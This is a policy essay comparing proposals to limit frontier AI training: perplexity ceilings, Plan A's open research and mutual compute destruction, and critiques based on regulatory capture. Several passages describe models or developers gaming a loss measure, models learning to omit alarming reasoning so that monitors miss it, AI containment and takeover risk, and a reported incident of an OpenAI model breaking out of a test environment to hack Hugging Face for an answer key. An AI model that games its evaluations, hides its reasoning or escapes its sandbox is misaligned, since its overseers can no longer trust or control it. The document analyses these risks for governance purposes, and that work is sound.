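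KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explained that OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50 percent.

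Companies would promise not to go below an agreed loss until they met a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki does not propose a figure for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He does want companies to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

Loss has an advantage over FLOP as a measure because it would reflect gains from better algorithms, which gradually make a FLOP limit less strict. A regulator could also apply a loss limit before a run began, since scaling laws can forecast the loss.

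But nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A treaty could therefore define the ceiling precisely and still set it at the wrong level.

OpenAI's proposal also has no independent judge, so each company would in effect license itself. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But they named no outside verifier or government overseer in their essay, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

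### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published the loss curve of Anthropic's models, which AI companies rarely disclose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explained that outsiders can compare the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's but not its height, because each company uses its own data and units.

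Kaplan's main objection is that the loss measures only pre-training and takes no account of reinforcement learning. Anthropic also gives models an overall capability score. Two Chinese accounts, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reported these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability score |
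|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were built on base models that predicted text almost equally well, but o1 and o3 had much more reinforcement learning and learned to reason at length before answering. A rule against training models to a loss even slightly lower than theirs would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but was the weaker model. OpenAI's figures show the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss.

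Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tries to estimate how much progress would continue under a ceiling. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best of those models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading companies, a ceiling could at most halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies barred from improving pre-training would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

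Kaplan expects them to turn to reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". If the scoring has a loophole, training can reward the model for using it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. It reported evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A perplexity ceiling alone could therefore favour the unreadable agent over a model with better pre-training and little reinforcement learning, even though the agent is probably riskier.

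Companies could also manipulate the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z.

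A developer could also raise the loss in a way that is harder to spot. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a one-in-a-billion probability to a symbol that makes up 1 percent of the test text. Each appearance of the symbol then adds 20.7 to the total, which raises the average to about 0.96. By this measure, the model would appear weaker than GPT-4. Changing how the model divides text into tokens can have a similar effect. If the logarithms for a passage add up to −100, the loss is 0.80 when the passage has 125 tokens and 0.91 when it has 110.

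An auditor could remove the token effect by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen and colleagues also propose that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to recover any ability the developer had hidden. They think auditors would notice blatant cheating, but admit that auditors could struggle to tell honest changes of method from dishonest ones. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write "a viable safety case", because it is a concrete number.

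Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the ceiling stopped them from using the results. If the ceiling rose, or one company broke it, those methods could quickly make up the delayed progress. Rivals might also steal them. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit progress in pre-training algorithms as well as the training runs themselves. Licensing would then lead to the same controls on research that MIRI found necessary for a halt.

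They still support even the simple version, provided that a reasonable third party acts as judge, because it would gain time and companies could amend the standard later. Kaplan would prefer to track the loss together with how capable a model is after training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies. The additional things he would track are closer to the real dangers, but each is harder to measure than the loss, and a regulator would still have to decide how to weigh a better score on one against a worse score on another. Perplexity seems more useful as one condition of a licence than as the whole test.

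### A shared goal before shared rules

David Manheim thinks this kind of difficulty is no reason to delay negotiations. He argues that countries with a clear, shared goal tend to end up with strong treaties, and that they can work out the technical rules along the way. This is his reply to the common objection that nobody knows what the technical rules of an AI treaty should be.

Manheim's example of failure is the pandemic treaty. In 2021 the member states of the World Health Organization agreed that they urgently needed a binding agreement after COVID-19, but they disagreed about what governments should have done differently. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, others stronger health systems or better supply chains. Governments had years to settle the details but no common aim to guide them. In Manheim's view, the result was a jumble of general promises that left every country in full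 control of its own health policy.

Manheim contrasts this with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to place all nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union proposed a different method for the same goal, and neither plan was adopted. But governments and the public still wanted to avoid nuclear war, so countries dealt with the problem piece by piece. They limited nuclear tests in 1963, agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and began to cap missile numbers in 1972. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence could start from an equally simple goal, that nobody builds it until people are sure it is safe. If a company found a way around the rules, officials would tell it to stop and then update the rules.

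This argument is persuasive about thresholds, lists of chips and inspection schedules, which negotiators can revise, but less persuasive about the standard for a licence. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over numbers, but both could recognise a nuclear explosion, and the test ban did not require a theory of which explosions were safe. Manheim's proposed goal contains the words "sure" and "safe", which governments could interpret differently. One might be sure once a model's reasoning was readable, while another might accept nothing short of a mathematical proof. Both could sign without settling that difference, and would then have agreed on little more than the health ministers did in 2021.

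The nuclear treaty also came slowly, in 1968, twenty-two years after the Baruch Plan. Manheim acknowledges that the world was lucky weapons programmes advanced gradually in the meantime. This is why he wants talks on AI to begin now.

The exchange over perplexity gives some support to both sides. Because they both wanted to slow down, two fierce competitors published data they had long kept secret, before anyone had settled the rules. But within twelve days Anthropic had described serious flaws in the first proposed measure, and the companies have not agreed on a replacement. They are also both American firms with similar methods, and neither was asking to inspect the other.

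A shared goal could at least settle what happens when experts disagree. Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, where they tried to define which uses of computing power make AI more capable. They wanted a definition that companies could not evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but they make exceptions for some safety research and product work. They would rather restrict harmless work by mistake than let dangerous work through, and they suggest dropping exceptions that prove too hard to judge.

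A licensing treaty could follow the same principle. It would refuse every run above the threshold at first, then allow one category at a time, once American and Chinese experts both accepted the evidence for it. The proof-writing model might qualify early. The general agent would have to wait until its developer could show what reasoning the agent was using.

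## The case for opening all AI research to view and banning what looks dangerous

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments, rival companies and the public would watch frontier research as it happened. The United States and China would ban a practice once it alarmed enough people with influence. Nobody would need to define a safe training run in advance, whereas a licensing body has to decide what to ask for before it has seen what developers will invent.

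The scenario, published in July 2026, covers the years up to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Its six authors advise governments to carry out the plan and forecast what would happen if they did. In the scenario, the plan delays superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040.

### From counting chips to a second pause

In the scenario, an American president proposes a joint slowdown in 2029 and China accepts. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives two reasons why China might agree. China shares many of the United States' fears about the speed of AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

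The two governments would first locate the chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that companies would start by declaring purchases of more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $100 million. Within a year, the declarations would cover every company with more than about 2,800, or 0.001 percent of the world's total. Investigators would fail to trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because of smuggling and scrapped chips. Satellite images would later reveal about half of these, and the governments would offer cash and an amnesty for the rest. Alexander puts the share of existing chips they could find at 98.5 percent.

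Meanwhile, both countries stop all new training for about six months. Companies can still sell access to existing models, and each country installs devices in the other's data centres to check that those centres are only running inference. Most other countries join before the end of the year, forming what the scenario calls the Consortium.

Training resumes in 2030 on condition that almost all research is public. The same companies do the work and each government regulates its own companies, so there is no equivalent of MIRI's technical body. The two countries agree on a capability ceiling and raise it together. Both governments steer companies towards improving models with more chips instead of better algorithms, because they can shut down a data centre but can't withdraw an algorithm once people know it.

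In the story, they stop raising the ceiling on AI capability in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Alexander thinks people could contain models at that level, but not a superintelligence, by keeping them in guarded data centres where AIs from other companies and countries watch them and humans check anything suspicious. Vast numbers of these expert models then work on alignment, and they make enough progress for development towards superintelligence to resume in 2040. If they did not, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

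### Why the plan does not simply stop

Alexander argues that governments would have only a decade or two to get what they wanted from a deal, partly because agreements decay. The New START nuclear treaty broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university carry out dangerous training. And a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers that safe AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics.

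Hamamoto's figures imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents in 2029, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 4.2 million. If someone linked them all together and ran them at the useful speed assumed earlier, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in a week. The AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve runaway progress. This baffled one reader, since the pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The hidden project's small share of computing power explains much of the difference. If progress were proportional to computing power, a project with 1.5 percent of the chips would need 67 years to do what the whole world could do in one. Published algorithms would shorten that, though nobody knows by how much.

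These arguments against a halt also apply to the plan's own pause in 2035. The project answers that expert-level AI would by then have helped to create reliable lie detectors and better ways of inspecting computers, so each side could be confident that the other had no hidden project. These tools would give the pause a real advantage over MIRI's halt, which would have to last without them, but they have not been invented yet.

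The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In its replies to readers, the AI Futures Project conceded that an indefinite halt might be better than its own plan. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

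The project also does not think its plan is likely to be adopted. In July the team put the chance of governments adopting Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Hamamoto reports a range of 3 to 15 percent across five of them, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate. Even if governments did adopt the plan, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His co-author Eli Lifland puts the chance of AI takeover at 28 percent under Plan A and 75 percent in a race at nearly full speed, though he has little confidence in the exact numbers. Lifland's estimate for Plan A covers a range of good and bad attempts at it, which may explain part of the gap between his figure and Kokotajlo's. The case for Plan A is therefore that every alternative the team has examined in detail looks worse, with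 the possible exception of a halt.

### Banning a discovery after everyone has seen it

The scenario gives an example of how a ban would come about. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice and begin to argue about it.

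The method could be worth a lot of money. But safety cases at that point depend on studying a model before its release, and little could be learned that way about a model that kept gaining abilities afterwards. The method would also help any hidden project. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, while American regulators and independent assessors want to ban it. The dispute reaches the US president, who calls Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. Their regulators then work out the details.

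A FLOP limit could easily have missed this discovery, since early experiments can be small. A licensing body might also have missed it if its forms, written two years earlier, had no question about whether a model would keep learning after release. Under Plan A, nobody had to think of that question in advance, as long as someone recognised the danger when the results appeared.

A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument after months of questioning AI companies and receiving answers vetted by their lawyers. Outsiders who have to ask for information must know in advance what will matter, so they cannot find problems nobody has thought of. If research were open, scientists could follow up anything odd and discuss it with anyone, which would help them agree on which practices were dangerous.

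Openness would make the agreed rules easier to enforce. A principle such as "do not put too much training pressure on a model's written reasoning" is hard to police from outside, because a company can always find a reading that suits it. If thousands of people, including engineers at rival companies, could see the training code, someone would probably notice a breach of the spirit of the rule, so the rule would not have to close every loophole in advance.

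The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken companies' incentive to develop risky methods. The developer of the unreadable agent might have chosen its faster form of reasoning, even if its engineers disliked the risk, because a competitor could be secretly working on the same thing. If all research were public, the company would know that no competitor was doing this. Competitors could also immediately use any method it developed, so it would be giving up readable reasoning for an advantage it could not keep. Some incentive would remain, because companies would still gain something from being first.

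### Dangers that are hard to see or impossible to unpublish

Continual learning is an easy example because experts could see at once why it mattered. One reader of the scenario imagined a harder case. An Indian company publishes a paper on a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Some academics begin to suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, but the standard tests do not show it, and the paper is too vague for them to reproduce the work. They write to the American safety institute, which is already dealing with complaints about biased European models, persuasive Brazilian ones and a data centre that is harming fish.

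Fuller publication would help when a paper is too vague to assess, but it would do less for an overworked institute, whose staff would have even more to read. AI could do some of the reading, but somebody would still have to decide which of many small improvements justified a dispute with a country such as India. If an advance came in small steps, no single step might ever look dangerous enough to bring to a president.

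Discoveries would also become public before they could be banned. By the time Xi agrees to the ban, anyone with a hidden data centre can read the Chinese company's results. The ban keeps the method out of declared data centres, where it might have been useful, but people who have read the results still know how it works.

A critic who commented on the launch post thinks this flaw could be fatal. Researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that people could build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make rules for giant data centres useless. The critic would prefer Chinese and American researchers to work in each other's laboratories under security clearances, with severe penalties for leaks. In the critic's view, AI has advanced mainly because researchers gave their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer, so open publication could speed up the progress the plan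 is meant to slow.

The project replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases. Another reader objected to the critic's alternative because, if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret without the other knowing. The critic agreed that this would be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly because it might provide more time.

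Neither side has a good answer to a discovery that would let people build superintelligence with few resources. Plan A is meant to make such a discovery less likely by limiting algorithm research in large data centres and removing much of the profit from it. One defender of the plan estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, but gave no source. Restricting research in large data centres would prevent most of the dangerous discoveries if that estimate is roughly right, but if it is badly wrong, the plan would make public the ideas it most needed to suppress.

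### Four degrees of openness

Under total research transparency, companies would train models on shared campuses monitored by American and Chinese auditors. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would be open to inspection, and members of the public could buy computing time there to run their own tests on unfinished models. But the weights, some of the training data and a few other details would stay in a store that no human could view directly. Ordinary conversations with chatbots would take place in separate data centres and would not have to be published.

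To make the weights harder to steal, the campus would send out only about one megabyte of data a second and record everything it sent in public. At that rate, a thief could copy a model with 100 billion weights in a little over two days, assuming two bytes per weight. A model a hundred times larger would take nearly eight months. Alexander says theft over the network would take decades, but that would require a far larger model or a tighter limit. The public record may be the better protection, because the thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research traffic that anyone could examine.

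The project compares this arrangement with three others. Its estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects are very rough, and the project team says it has no special expertise in security.

| Option | Who could examine the research | Algorithmic progress leaked | New large training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% | Yes |
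| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others see approved reports | About 47% | Yes |
| Protected algorithms | Researchers and auditors who cannot leave or send out information | About 14% | Yes |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody needs to; inspectors check that it is not happening | Not applicable | No |

Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would both have to approve any report before it left the site, and could black out sensitive passages. Much would still leak, because the researchers would go home each evening and an algorithm is often simple enough to remember. By the project's figures, filtering would prevent less than a third of the leakage that total transparency would allow. It would also deprive most outside scientists of the evidence they would need to challenge a safety case. That looks like a poor trade unless the auditors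 released nearly everything.

Protecting the algorithms would cut the leakage by almost four fifths. But researchers and auditors would have to live on site, cut off from the outside world. If they disagreed about continual learning, they could not ask a university for advice or explain the problem to their own governments in any detail. A government whose main fear was hidden projects might accept this, but it would be giving wide discretion to a few people whose verdicts nobody else could check.

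A ban on new frontier research would avoid the choice between hiding research and publishing it. Inspectors would only need to confirm that large-scale research had stopped, and neither country would have to show the other its algorithms. But both would give up new models and whatever those models could have contributed to alignment.

The project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects. Officials who cannot consult outsiders have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate, and those experts have an obvious conflict of interest. A small team of auditors might also be easier to fool than the whole world, because a company that doctored its records could not predict what analyses strangers would run on them.

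The project acknowledges that openness has drawbacks. A company might avoid studying how its models misbehave if it could not keep embarrassing results to itself. The leading companies would also lose the secrets that keep them ahead, and much of the US government would probably object to giving China the same information. Openness is the plan's central measure, but it is largely irreversible, which conflicts with the plan's principle of keeping progress reversible. Governments could tighten secrecy later but could never take back what they had already published.

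### Destroying each other's computers

Because the plan expands computing power while holding back its most dangerous uses, a collapse of the deal could be worse than never having made one. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that governments could suddenly turn the accumulated chips towards a race. How much this matters depends on how dangerous a race would have been without the deal. If it was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster would change little. But if a shortage of chips would have slowed progress and kept the risk to 10 percent, the extra chips could raise that risk dramatically.

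In the scenario, the world's stockpile reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, over 200 times the total that Hamamoto's figures imply for 2029. The project's remedy is mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal began, either with kill switches or by having the rival build them somewhere exposed. In the scenario, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy each other's new chips and return to roughly the computing power they had before it.

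The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence but would destroy machines instead of cities. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is an unexpected admirer who worries about powerful governments and companies controlling AI. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him calling a button that shuts everyone down a big improvement on one that lets its owner disable only the people the owner dislikes.

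*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each side would see the other's research and destroy the other's computers, but provides almost no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. It asks whether the plan is to have regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis. The essay cites the continual-learning case as evidence. The scenario bans practices when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe, but countries usually sign agreements to narrow the scope for that kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, was supposed to settle trade disputes by procedure and not by the relative strength of the parties.

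The critic doubts that this gap is an oversight. If the United States and China had equal votes, they could deadlock, and neither would want to give another country the deciding vote. There is also no reason to think the stronger party would usually be right. The Consortium makes wise decisions in the scenario, but the critic cannot tell whether the project predicts this or hopes for it. Openness might keep both presidents well informed without ensuring that the better-informed argument won.

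The project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. It also argued that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the current situation.

The critic answered that the looseness would keep countries from signing. A leader who signed would be trading a vague danger from AI for the certainty that a rival could cripple the national economy, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might calculate that it depended less on advanced chips and would gain an advantage if everyone lost them, or it might fear that an unstable American president would act on impulse. Nuclear deterrence also relies on a clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the AI warning would come from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other.

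The project is right that seeing a dangerous experiment without an agreed way to stop it is better than not seeing it, and that an open quarrel in 2031 is better than a secret race. But when it compares the plan with the present, it leaves out the danger the plan adds, that somebody could destroy the computers over a misunderstanding or an unrelated dispute. It also doesn't answer the objection that a cautious government might refuse to sign the deal, even if the deal would help once in force.

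The threat of destruction also works badly for ordinary disputes. Suppose that losing the new data centres would cost the United States 20 percent of its economy. A president would have good reason to carry out the threat only over a practice expected to do more harm than that. If China introduced ten risky methods, each expected to do a tenth as much harm as such a practice, the threat would not be believable against any one of them, even though their combined harm would be just as great. The project needs to set smaller penalties for smaller breaches before the first crisis.

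A default rule would fill part of the gap. The two governments could agree that if either challenged a practice, both countries would stop it until both consented to resume. This would resemble the mutual veto in MIRI's draft, but apply to particular methods instead of every large run. Neither side would need a casting vote, and a country that vetoed a method would also deny it to its own companies. The two countries would not lose equally. A country with fewer chips might have more to gain from a method that needs less data, and its rival could block the method for that reason while citing safety. Still, the continual-learning experiments would stop when the Americans objected, before the two presidents began arguing.

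## The case that such an agreement would come to work against its purpose

MIRI's halt, the licensing schemes and Plan A all leave some decisions to officials, and a veto stops a dangerous experiment only if the officials who hold it want to use it. Some critics fear those officials more than they fear having no agreement. These critics expect that within a few years, even without bribery, the officials would be letting riskier runs through and holding up safer ones. Economists and political scientists have long studied how well-meant institutions come to work against their founders' intentions, and a training treaty would be vulnerable to most of the problems they describe.

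### Companies that write the standard

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. An airline rule can matter a lot to a few companies but little to each passenger who pays slightly more because of it. The companies study every draft and remember which politicians helped them, while most voters never hear of the rule. Stigler thought that established companies particularly wanted protection from new competitors.

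AI training fits this pattern well. One company profits from a risky run, while eight billion people bear the risk, and few of them can assess it. The leading companies also employ most of the experts, so a treaty body would probably recruit from those companies and ask their staff to help draft its standard. These staff would tend to describe good practice as whatever their own companies already did.

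Suppose the standard required a large security department and two years of incident reports. The general agent's developer might have both, while the proof-writing company, as a newcomer, had neither. If MIRI's estimate is scaled up, a single run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would triple the newcomer's costs for one such run but add only 4 percent for a company making fifty. The newcomer might then never apply for a licence for its narrow, readable model, while the larger developer would get one for its unreadable agent.

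Stigler's theory, though, predicts that regulators will protect established companies from competition, not that they will approve dangerous training runs. Keeping newcomers out would also leave fewer developers to inspect. Capture would reverse the treaty's purpose only if the established companies' methods were riskier than the methods they kept out. That is plausible, because those companies have invested heavily in general agents, but it does not follow from capture alone.

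### Old methods and familiar tests

The sociologist Robert Merton described in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) how organisations train officials to follow rules and reward them for it, until following the rules becomes the goal and officials lose sight of what the rules were for. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, the pilot who flew the explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because Byrd's expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence.

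A researcher might invent a training method that makes a model's reasoning much easier to check. The method would not be on the treaty's list of approved methods, and the official handling the application would have nothing to compare it with. The official would be blamed if they approved it and something went wrong, but if they refused, nobody would find out what the method might have prevented.

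The next application is for a general agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, but on fifty times as many tasks as any earlier model. Every technique is on the list, and the official can cite a dozen similar approvals. The risky run starts that week, when the safer method is still waiting for a committee. This danger applies mainly to licensing. Under MIRI's halt, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would block the agent's training run however familiar its methods were, unless it had an exemption.

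Developers would also adapt to whatever the officials measured. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose developers submit 100 models for licences, and 20 of the models are dangerous. At first, 90 percent of the safe models pass the test and 20 percent of the dangerous ones do. Officials license 72 safe models and 4 dangerous ones, so about 5 percent of licensed models are dangerous. The developers then learn what is in the test. Those with dangerous models have the most to gain from training their models to pass it, and they do so until 95 percent of the dangerous models pass. Officials now license 72 safe models and 19 dangerous ones, so about 21 percent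 of licensed models are dangerous, slightly more than the 20 percent expected if officials had chosen models at random.

A requirement for readable reasoning could fail in the same way. If regulators rejected models whose written reasoning alarmed them, developers would be tempted to penalise alarming reasoning during training. A model could learn to leave out such reasoning without changing its behaviour. Inspectors would then lose the warning that the requirement was meant to give them.

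### Small changes that nobody can reverse

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll explained in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) why legislators often fail to correct an agency that departs from their intentions. Once the agency has changed the policy, some of the politicians who wrote the law may prefer the new one, and they can block any attempt to restore the old one.

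The same could happen between two governments with vetoes. Suppose the United States wants a treaty with a strictness of 4 out of 10, China wants an 8, and they settle on 6. Inspectors then become more lenient, without a vote, until the treaty is a 5 in practice. China asks to return to 6, but the United States refuses because 5 is closer to what it wanted. Any level between 4 and 8 is stable in this way, since any change would leave one side worse off. The mutual veto therefore makes it hard to reverse a harmful change in enforcement, even though it also makes it hard to approve a dangerous run.

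The proof-writing company's request for web browsing shows how such a habit might begin. Officials allow the model to browse so it can look up documentation. The next company cites that decision and asks for email so its model can ask programmers questions. Another also asks for online purchasing so its model can rent computers. Each request is only a little broader than the last, but officials eventually approve a general agent that they would have refused at the start.

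### Governments that exempt themselves

Security agencies would have the best excuse for an exemption, because they would run the secret tests of whether a model could break into military networks. To test the defences properly, an agency might ask to train a model that was very good at attacking networks. MIRI's draft lets officials exempt safety evaluations, and the agency could honestly describe the project as one. A rival country's agency would make the same request, and each government might accept the other's exemption in return for its own. Outside inspectors would then know least about the models trained to attack computer systems.

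A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that every plan except a complete shutdown has this problem. In the commenter's view, any plan that deals with AI's dangers without concentrating power has a nearly identical alternative that gives power to the people carrying it out, and governments and companies choosing between the two would always find it rational to pick the alternative.

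The commenter's example is privacy. Plan A would put nearly all AI use in data centres that governments could monitor. It would allow up to 100,000 H100-equivalents to serve consumers with a guarantee that nobody kept their conversations, and another 100 million with a partial guarantee. It would allow up to 100 billion with no such guarantee, a million times the fully private amount. Two governments could drop the guarantees and keep the rest of the plan.

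One of the plan's defenders replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be far better than a single dictator. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo went further and called Plan A very good at preventing AI dictatorships. Without runaway progress, a company or country six months ahead could not use its lead to take control of everyone else. Open research would also make it hard to train AIs to serve a president or chief executive in secret.

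The commenter's "always" is too strong, because the United States and China would each want a twin that favoured itself, and each could block the other's. The argument is much stronger for changes that suit both governments, such as letting them read their own citizens' conversations or exempting their own security agencies, because their rivalry would not prevent those changes.

### Pressure on regulators in China

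A treaty body would also depend on national officials. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models and licences for other models above a certain size. National regulators, independent of politics, would enforce the plan and could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. A researcher who tested the plan against Chinese politics thought it was unrealistic to assume such independence. Chinese regulators work within a system led by the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow current priorities.

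Local officials could cause as much trouble as national ones, because they earn promotion through growth and investment. Provincial officials might back a local AI laboratory, help shape its safety assessments and find reasons to delay inspections. After 2013, officials in the smoggy provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories in much the same way, under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

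A laboratory could also evade the rules without any help. In one of the researcher's scenarios, it trains several models that are each below the size limit, passes a basic audit and then merges them into a much more capable model. The regulators rely on the laboratory's own paperwork and don't notice the increase in capability.

The researcher would rather repair the plan than abandon it. China's civil nuclear industry has a fairly good record. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, but they are technically competent and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI treaty could require competence and checkable results instead of political independence. It could also provide local authorities with equipment and trainers, which would be a tactful way to monitor them. The researcher adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently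 be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

### How Plan A's authors expect it to fail

The AI Futures Project takes the danger from regulators seriously. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A, once in force, would most likely go wrong because regulators would approve dangerous AIs they mistakenly believed were safe. The project's appendix on failure describes regulators who defer too much to the companies they oversee, decision-makers who underestimate the risks in a safety case because they want their own project to succeed, and a leader who decides to race ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him. In these scenarios, the monitoring works but people explain away its warnings.

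Kokotajlo expects such a mistake early in the deal, since regulators would gain skill with time and open research would help scientists correct them. Capture and drift would instead make regulators worse over time. Both could happen in the same institution, whose staff might become better at recognising a dangerous run while losing the will to refuse it.

The project has also run about ten exercises of Plan A, with people playing governments, companies and AIs. These went better on average than the exercises that began without a deal, but several ended badly. In one game, players limited computing power without seeing what anyone used it for. They made little progress on alignment, and a new American administration then removed the limits, raced to superintelligence and lost control of it. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened about twice. In another game the AIs were safe, but the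 American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi. Ten games played by interested volunteers can't show how likely any of this is, but they do show that people who know the plan well can find ways for a government to make it fail.

The deal could also collapse, leaving far more chips for a race than before. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the project's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Forethought expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It estimates that runaway progress would be 25 times as fast if the deal ended in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it ended in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in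 the second.

Kokotajlo thinks the world would still be no worse off than if it had never made the deal, because alignment research would have advanced and countries would destroy the new chips. This depends heavily on countries destroying the chips. If the chips survived and the race were very short, a few years of extra research would help little.

Opponents of a pause made a version of this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. One calculated in an essay that better chips alone would make AI systems 16 times as fast over a ten-year pause, so ending it suddenly would cause a dangerous jump. The same opponent predicted that a pause would drive research underground and into less careful countries, and that safety researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on weak models. MIRI's later draft addresses part of this argument by also restricting chip research.

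The essay's optimism about alignment has held up less well. It said it was hard to imagine GPT-4 being much better aligned and predicted that training would remove any hidden bad intentions. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for an answer key. The risk of a sudden jump remains, but continuing to train larger models looks less like the safe alternative than it did in 2023.

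### A threshold word loses its meaning

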